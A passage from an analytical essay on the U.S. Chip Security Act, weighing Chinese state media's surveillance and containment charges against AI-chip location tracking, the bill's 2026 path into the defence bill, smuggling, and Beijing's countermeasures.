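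CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, published the most moderate commentary in mid-August, *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*. Durdu wrote it as an outside contributor, and an editor's note said the views were not necessarily CGTN's. Durdu accepted that the bill had "legitimate national security concerns" behind it and summarised its main duties correctly. But Durdu cited "U.S. intelligence insights" for the claim that American chips may already have licence locks and usage monitoring. Those functions closely match the list that Yuyuan Tantian took from the report by CNAS, which is not an intelligence agency.

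Zeng treated the shipment trackers as proof of a surveillance empire, while Durdu cited them as evidence that the United States could enforce its export controls without putting surveillance into the chip.

### Whether tracking hardware is surveillance

The surveillance charge makes sense even without a kill switch. A company that buys a chip normally decides where to keep it and whom to tell. Under the bill, a foreign government would attach a condition to the chip that lasts after the sale and that the buyer could not refuse. The U.S. Senate text would also let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every covered chip and require licence holders to supply the information.

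Supporters reply that a location check reads no data. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that it would give only a general, country-level location. The CAIS Action Fund adds that operators already monitor each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal when a company is training an AI model, much more than a rough location would reveal.

This is a good answer to the fear that pings would expose a user's work, but it is less reassuring about what might come later, because the May 2025 text also told Commerce to study "workload verification". The August draft dropped this, but the idea apparently returned. Shortly before the March 2026 committee vote, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, complained in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that the latest version raised the possibility of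 requiring workload verification.

The bill would also let Commerce demand location data for its record without any sign of wrongdoing. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overlooks this when it says that the data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, and that the bill "does not permit government surveillance". Although a single entry would reveal little, a complete record would show roughly how much advanced computing power each foreign company had and where, which any rival government would like to know.

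"Surveillance" is therefore a fair description of a government register of who holds which chips, but it is misleading if it suggests that the US government would see what those chips are computing. The word fits the shipment trackers best, since investigators hid them from the recipients. But investigators used those trackers in particular cases, and the bill would not authorise or expand their use.

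### A new way into the chip

Durdu also warned that tracking mechanisms could become "attack vectors". A location check needs software that answers messages from outside, and any such software can contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Several American critics make the same argument. Two months before the summons, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, warned in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that "call home" features would invite manipulation and could broadcast sensitive locations.

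The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, points out that Nvidia sells the same chips in the United States and to US allies. An attacker who broke the mechanism could locate chips in American government, military and business systems, or perhaps disable them. The group read the May text's study clause much as Xinhua did, writing that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch. This reading omits the assessment Commerce would first have had to make, but it shows that someone with no wish to defend China could misread the clause the same way.

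Supporters reply that the checks would rely on security features the chips already have. Foster made this point in S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025), describing cryptographic challenges that only a chip with the right secret key can answer. Nvidia's customers already use similar checks to confirm that a chip is running the right software.

Signed replies prevent impersonation, but they do not remove bugs from the code that reads incoming messages or protect the database that stores the results. The harm a bug could do depends on the design. If the location software runs separately and cannot control the chip, an attacker who takes it over might learn only a rough position. If the software shares a privileged channel with firmware updates, the attacker might be able to shut down the chip.

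Audits avoid the problem because they add nothing to the chip. The U.S. House redraft of 15 July 2025 allowed them and stated that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require hardware-based location checks or anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. But Zeng and Durdu were writing about the May text, then the official version, which required a mechanism on every covered chip. Their objection was reasonable at the time. It is weaker now but still applies, because Commerce could choose pings over audits.

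### The trust of third countries

Zeng predicted that buyers would look elsewhere if they came to see American chips as "Trojan horses for surveillance". John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, raised a similar concern in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), saying that rushing unproven features into law risked "undermining global trust" in American chips. Flynn expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as free of tracking.

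The fullest version of this argument is in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. CSIS compares the bill to the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly out of concern that its software gives the United States some control over it. CSIS thinks European and Israeli chipmakers could similarly attract customers by appearing more neutral.

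One reply is that large cloud operators already track their own hardware. Reuters, citing two sources, reported that Google tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres for security purposes. Location tracking is evidently compatible with running a large cloud business, but Google's practice is weak evidence of how a foreign buyer would react to the bill. Google chose to track its own chips and keeps the results, whereas a Malaysian operator would be doing it because a foreign government required it, and that government could ask for the results.

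A stronger reply is that the alternative to a chip with a location check is likely to be no American chip, which a buyer may like less. If BIS cannot tell whether chips stay in Malaysia, it may refuse to license them. This argument holds only while American chips are clearly better than the competition, and Chinese chips are improving. None of these critics offers survey or sales evidence that location checks would drive buyers away. Nvidia's decision to make foreign neoclouds use its location software may provide the first real evidence.

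Nobody has shown that the H20 had a tracking or shutdown feature. CSIS presents the H20 affair as an early example of the backlash that embedded security features can provoke, but it is better evidence that an accusation alone can hurt sales, especially when the accuser can also tell companies what to buy. State media were therefore helping to create the distrust they predicted. CSIS also expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach.

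### What the agreement of American critics is worth

American critics with no reason to help the CAC, including Hoefer and the Semiconductor Industry Association, made similar arguments about security and trust, so these arguments are not just Chinese propaganda. The association's members do want to sell more chips in China and elsewhere, which is a reason to treat the industry's predictions of lost sales with some caution.

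The American critics do not support the rest of the Chinese case. None of them reports finding a backdoor in the H20, and Flynn calls allied worries about American technology "unfounded". They also want export controls to work, and they propose measures that Beijing would dislike at least as much as location checks. Hoefer recommends stricter vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers, while CSIS wants more investigators for BIS and new rules to stop China from renting American computing power through the cloud.

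The agreement is also not fully independent. Zeng quoted Reber, Yuyuan Tantian relied on CNAS, and Durdu cited unnamed "cybersecurity analysts". State media were partly repeating an American debate but left out that most of the American participants supported the controls.

### The comparison with Huawei

Zeng accused Washington of spying while "accusing others of spying", but did not mention Huawei. The comparison with Huawei comes from Zhang and Woo (2025), in *China Calls US a 'Surveillance Empire' on Chip-Shipment Tracking*, a Reuters report on the commentary. They noted that the United States banned the sale and import of new telecommunications equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms in 2022, citing national security, and increased its scrutiny of Chinese-made cars in January 2025. Both measures were partly a response to what China could do with the products. The argument is that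 the same concern about possible future use should be enough to exclude Nvidia.

The usual reply is that a public legal requirement differs from a secret backdoor because anyone can read the Chip Security Act, Congress can amend it, and a buyer would know about the location check before paying.

That difference matters, but it does not settle the comparison. American officials also worried about Huawei because of a public law, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges Chinese organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. The fact that the law was public did not reassure them, because they were concerned about the power it gave the Chinese government. A Chinese official can reasonably raise the same concern about the powers that the Chip Security Act would give Commerce, but those powers are much narrower. The act deals with where certain chips are and who has them,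 while the Chinese law covers intelligence work in general.

The shipment trackers weaken the reply further because they were secret. They were also separate from the product, and a recipient could find and remove them, as some resellers did, whereas hidden code in firmware would be much harder to find. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications quoted by Ma and Wu, noted that Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design secret and its key drivers and firmware closed, so outsiders cannot quickly check the chip for backdoors. This is a good reason to keep foreign chips out of sensitive systems. It applies equally to Chinese equipment in American networks, so a Chinese commentator who uses it against Nvidia cannot also dismiss the American case against Huawei for lack of proof.

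## The 2026 protests against the bill as containment

Chinese ministries and diplomats repeatedly criticised American chip legislation in 2026, arguing that the United States was using export controls to hold back Chinese industry and that this was damaging world trade. They no longer called the legislation spying, and most of their statements concerned measures other than the Chip Security Act.

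### From the committee to the defence bill

After the committee vote of 26 March 2026, the Chip Security Act would normally have needed separate votes in both chambers. The NDAA offered a faster route, since Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in mid-July the Senate's version of the NDAA was set to absorb the Chip Security Act and two other bills. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines and give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules.

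Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October. A scandal then broke over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials have investigated over chip smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported on 24 November that enough Republicans now favoured tighter controls that a bill might pass with a veto-proof majority. That margin could matter because the Trump administration had been loosening some controls.

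On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills. He had not signalled support before, according to the Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

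Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December, so its wording on location verification was still unknown. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that Commerce could still choose audits over pings. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports all three bills, was stricter, saying any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Congress could also still drop the bills from the final text. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, against a similar limit on chip sales, the Gain AI Act, and Congress left it out of that year's defence package.

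### What the Chinese statements were about

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | American measure or report in question | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April | Commerce Ministry | MATCH Act and other bills approved in committee on 22 April | Damage to the trade order and chip supply chains |
| May | Foreign Ministry | MATCH Act | National security overstretched, Chinese industry suppressed |
| 4 June | Commerce Ministry | US Commerce Department's closing of chip "loopholes" | Harm to Chinese companies and supply chains |
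| July | Embassy in Washington | Plan to add the three bills to the NDAA | Supply chains disrupted, Chinese companies blocked |
| 12 November | Foreign Ministry | Reported purchases of H200 chips by a Chinese university | National security overstretched, discriminatory lists |
| 17 November | Foreign and Commerce Ministries | US rule on remote access to chips | Interference in China's trade with other countries |

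The April statement was not a protest against the Chip Security Act, though it is easy to mistake for one. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee’s Passage*, China's Ministry of Commerce answered a question about "the MATCH Act and other export control bills" that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed on 22 April. The committee had announced its approval of the Chip Security Act four weeks earlier, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), and the bill is not among the fifteen that FDD Action urged members to support on 22 April. However, The Next Web's *The US wants to cut off China’s chip equipment* lists it among the bills that advanced that day.

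The embassy's statement in July came closest to a protest against this bill. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, acknowledged that the NDAA was a domestic American matter but objected to "inserting negative content about China into the draft legislation". Liu warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". In the passages Chow quotes, Liu did not single out the Chip Security Act. No Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to Scott's endorsement by 4 December.

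### Why tracking disappeared from the official complaint

None of these statements mentions location tracking, backdoors or kill switches. The official objection had therefore moved from surveillance to trade, though Beijing may still have been worried about surveillance. The CAC, which made the original charge, is responsible for data security, while the Commerce Ministry is responsible for trade. Most of the questions that the Commerce and Foreign Ministries answered were about chipmaking machines or rented computing power, which rarely involve chip tracking.

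Liu could have mentioned tracking, since one of the three bills was about it. But the other two threatened China with a larger and more certain loss. The Chip Security Act had also become harder to attack as surveillance since 2025, because it now allowed audits and stated that it did not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

Chinese officials may also avoid protesting against location tracking because doing so would come close to admitting that smuggled chips are in China. According to Faisal, Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s to China. If few covered chips arrive there legally, most of the chips that a location check would find there will be smuggled.

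### The containment argument

The Chinese statements most often accuse Washington of "overstretching" national security. They object that the United States treats ordinary commercial goods like weapons, which any government may refuse to sell to a rival. The Chip Security Act gives this complaint some support, because it checks whether a chip has illegally reached a country regardless of who is using it there. The existing controls may prevent a Chinese hospital from getting a chip just as they prevent an army laboratory from getting one.

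American supporters reply that military and civilian uses are hard to separate. The same chip can train a shopping service or a targeting system, and Talking Points Memo cites a New York Times report that the Chinese military has been "openly seeking" Nvidia's chips since 2019. This is a serious reason to control the most powerful chips, but an army can use almost any good computer, so the argument sets no obvious limit on which chips to control. This lack of a limit is what Beijing means by overstretching.

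The complaint about third countries appeared most clearly on 17 November, the day after the US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because of a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China. CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026) adds that the rule also applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called this "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that one country enforces its law on people and companies in another.

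Guo's charge also fits the Chip Security Act, although Guo was talking about something else. The March text, as Rehman quotes it, covers any chip "exported, reexported, or in-country transferred". If one Malaysian cloud company sold its chips to another within Malaysia, an American law that Malaysians had no say in would still require a check on them.

Supporters can answer that American export controls already apply when goods are resold. The countries concerned may also want to stop smuggling. Megaspeed says Malaysia's trade ministry joined BIS and Nvidia in inspecting its operations. In the reported remarks, neither Chinese ministry cited a complaint from any of the five governments whose trade it was defending. Still, a government may cooperate with Washington only because it needs the chips, so cooperation is weak evidence that it likes the arrangement.

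The warning about supply chains is a strong objection to the MATCH Act but a weak one to the Chip Security Act. The Dutch company ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue from chipmaking machines in China, and American suppliers also depend on that market. The MATCH Act's first version would have banned the servicing of certain machines already installed in Chinese factories. Negotiators later softened the ban to a requirement for US permission. The Chip Security Act's location checks do not stop factories from running or lawful buyers from receiving chips. They could delay some deliveries and add costs, but they would seriously disrupt only smugglers.

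The best evidence for Beijing's last charge, that the United States wants to hold back Chinese industry, comes from Americans. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" after the committee approved the Chip Security Act. FDD Action argues for controls partly on the ground that Chinese AI companies are limited by access to computing power rather than by money or engineers. Both also cite China's military, so they would deny suppressing commerce for its own sake, but slowing Chinese AI is clearly part of what they want.

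### Whether the bill adds any limits

The best reply to the containment charge is that diversion is already illegal. The March text is concerned with whether a chip has been "illegally diverted", so it checks compliance with existing limits. Representative Huizenga, the House sponsor, made the same point after the vote in *UNANIMOUS*, presenting the bill as a response to smuggling that continues "despite current export controls". The bill itself does not ban sales to any Chinese company that may lawfully buy today.

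This is legally correct, but the practical effect would be larger. FDD Action cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If both claims are right, better enforcement would take away hardware that Chinese companies now use and could not easily replace. They would experience this as a new restriction, even though they never had a legal right to the chips.

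Supporters claim that verification could increase sales outside China, and the November rule also makes that claim more concrete, because BIS must now decide on licences for five countries it considers risky. A Malaysian data centre that could prove every week where its chips were would have a stronger case for a licence than one that could only give assurances, though the bill would not require BIS to grant one.

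None of this would satisfy Beijing, because it considers the export controls themselves unjust. It would not be reassured to hear that the new law only makes those controls work.

This objection is stronger now that the bill could pass alongside new sales limits. When Cotton introduced it in 2025, its sponsors could present it as an alternative to tighter limits. In the NDAA, it would be combined with the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell sales and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Location checks would then help enforce the new ban as well as the existing rules, even though the Chip Security Act adds no sales limits of its own.

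The package would also make the limits harder to negotiate away. As of April 2026 the US government already refused most applications to sell Blackwell-class chips to China, so the ban would change current sales less than it appears to. But Trump relaxed the policy on the H200 in January, and a president could not simply drop a statute. FDD Action counts this as an advantage, writing that controls in law "prevent Beijing from treating every summit as a chance to unwind rules". Chinese negotiators may mind losing that chance as much as losing the chips.

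### What officials say about smuggling

Chinese officials have said little when asked about smuggling itself. On 12 November a reporter asked about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had obtained several H200s despite the export controls. Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry replied, "I am not aware of the specific situation you mentioned", then criticised American lists and the suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

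China's response to the Megaspeed affair was a firmer denial, but it concerned alleged spying. The New York Times had reported on 29 October that US intelligence agencies believed a senior Megaspeed executive was passing information to Beijing. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Guo called the story "groundless speculation" and an attempt to smear China. The denial did not address whether smuggled chips reach China.

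Megaspeed responded to the smuggling allegation in December 2025, saying that repeated on-site inspections over six months had found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia also says that investigators debunked the claim. The US Commerce Department nevertheless passed its investigation to the Justice Department, according to the Times. Singapore is investigating the company over suspected fraud, but its home affairs ministry said it had not investigated the executive over alleged ties to China.

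A company in Megaspeed's position could use regular signed replies from its chips to show investigators a continuous record, whereas an inspection covers only the day of the visit.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. Beijing has been evasive and has offered no other way to address the problem that the bill's supporters say they are trying to solve. Its complaint about containment may still be valid, since a rule can be both unjust and widely broken.

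### Threatened and existing countermeasures

In April, the Commerce Ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" if the bills became law. Its language was sharper in November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) quotes the ministry threatening "countermeasures" over the remote-access rule if the United States insisted on going its own way. No Chinese official has publicly threatened a specific penalty over the Chip Security Act.

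China already has the legal means to retaliate. On 7 April 2026 its cabinet, the State Council, published Order No. 834, which authorises legal action against companies that the authorities judge to be harming Chinese supply chains. More than 15 agencies monitor compliance. A foreign supplier that cut off a Chinese customer to obey an American law could presumably become a target, and would then be unable to satisfy both governments. Punishing such a supplier would also weaken China's objection to long-arm jurisdiction, since Beijing would be penalising companies for decisions they made abroad.

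Raw materials give China further leverage. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the bans for a year in November 2025 while keeping its licensing requirements. It also restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 and later eased some of those limits. Chinese chipmakers must buy half of their new equipment from domestic suppliers, a rule that threatens $18 billion a year in American sales, according to The Next Web's *China sharpens criticism of US chip-equipment bill as Trump arrives in Beijing*. These measures all predate the plan to put the three bills in the NDAA, and the equipment rule would serve China's goal of self-sufficiency even if Washington lifted its controls.

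Refusing to buy the chips is the countermeasure that best fits the complaint about tracking, and Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 in August 2025. But a boycott puts less pressure on a seller whose own government is about to ban the sale. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its most recent quarter.
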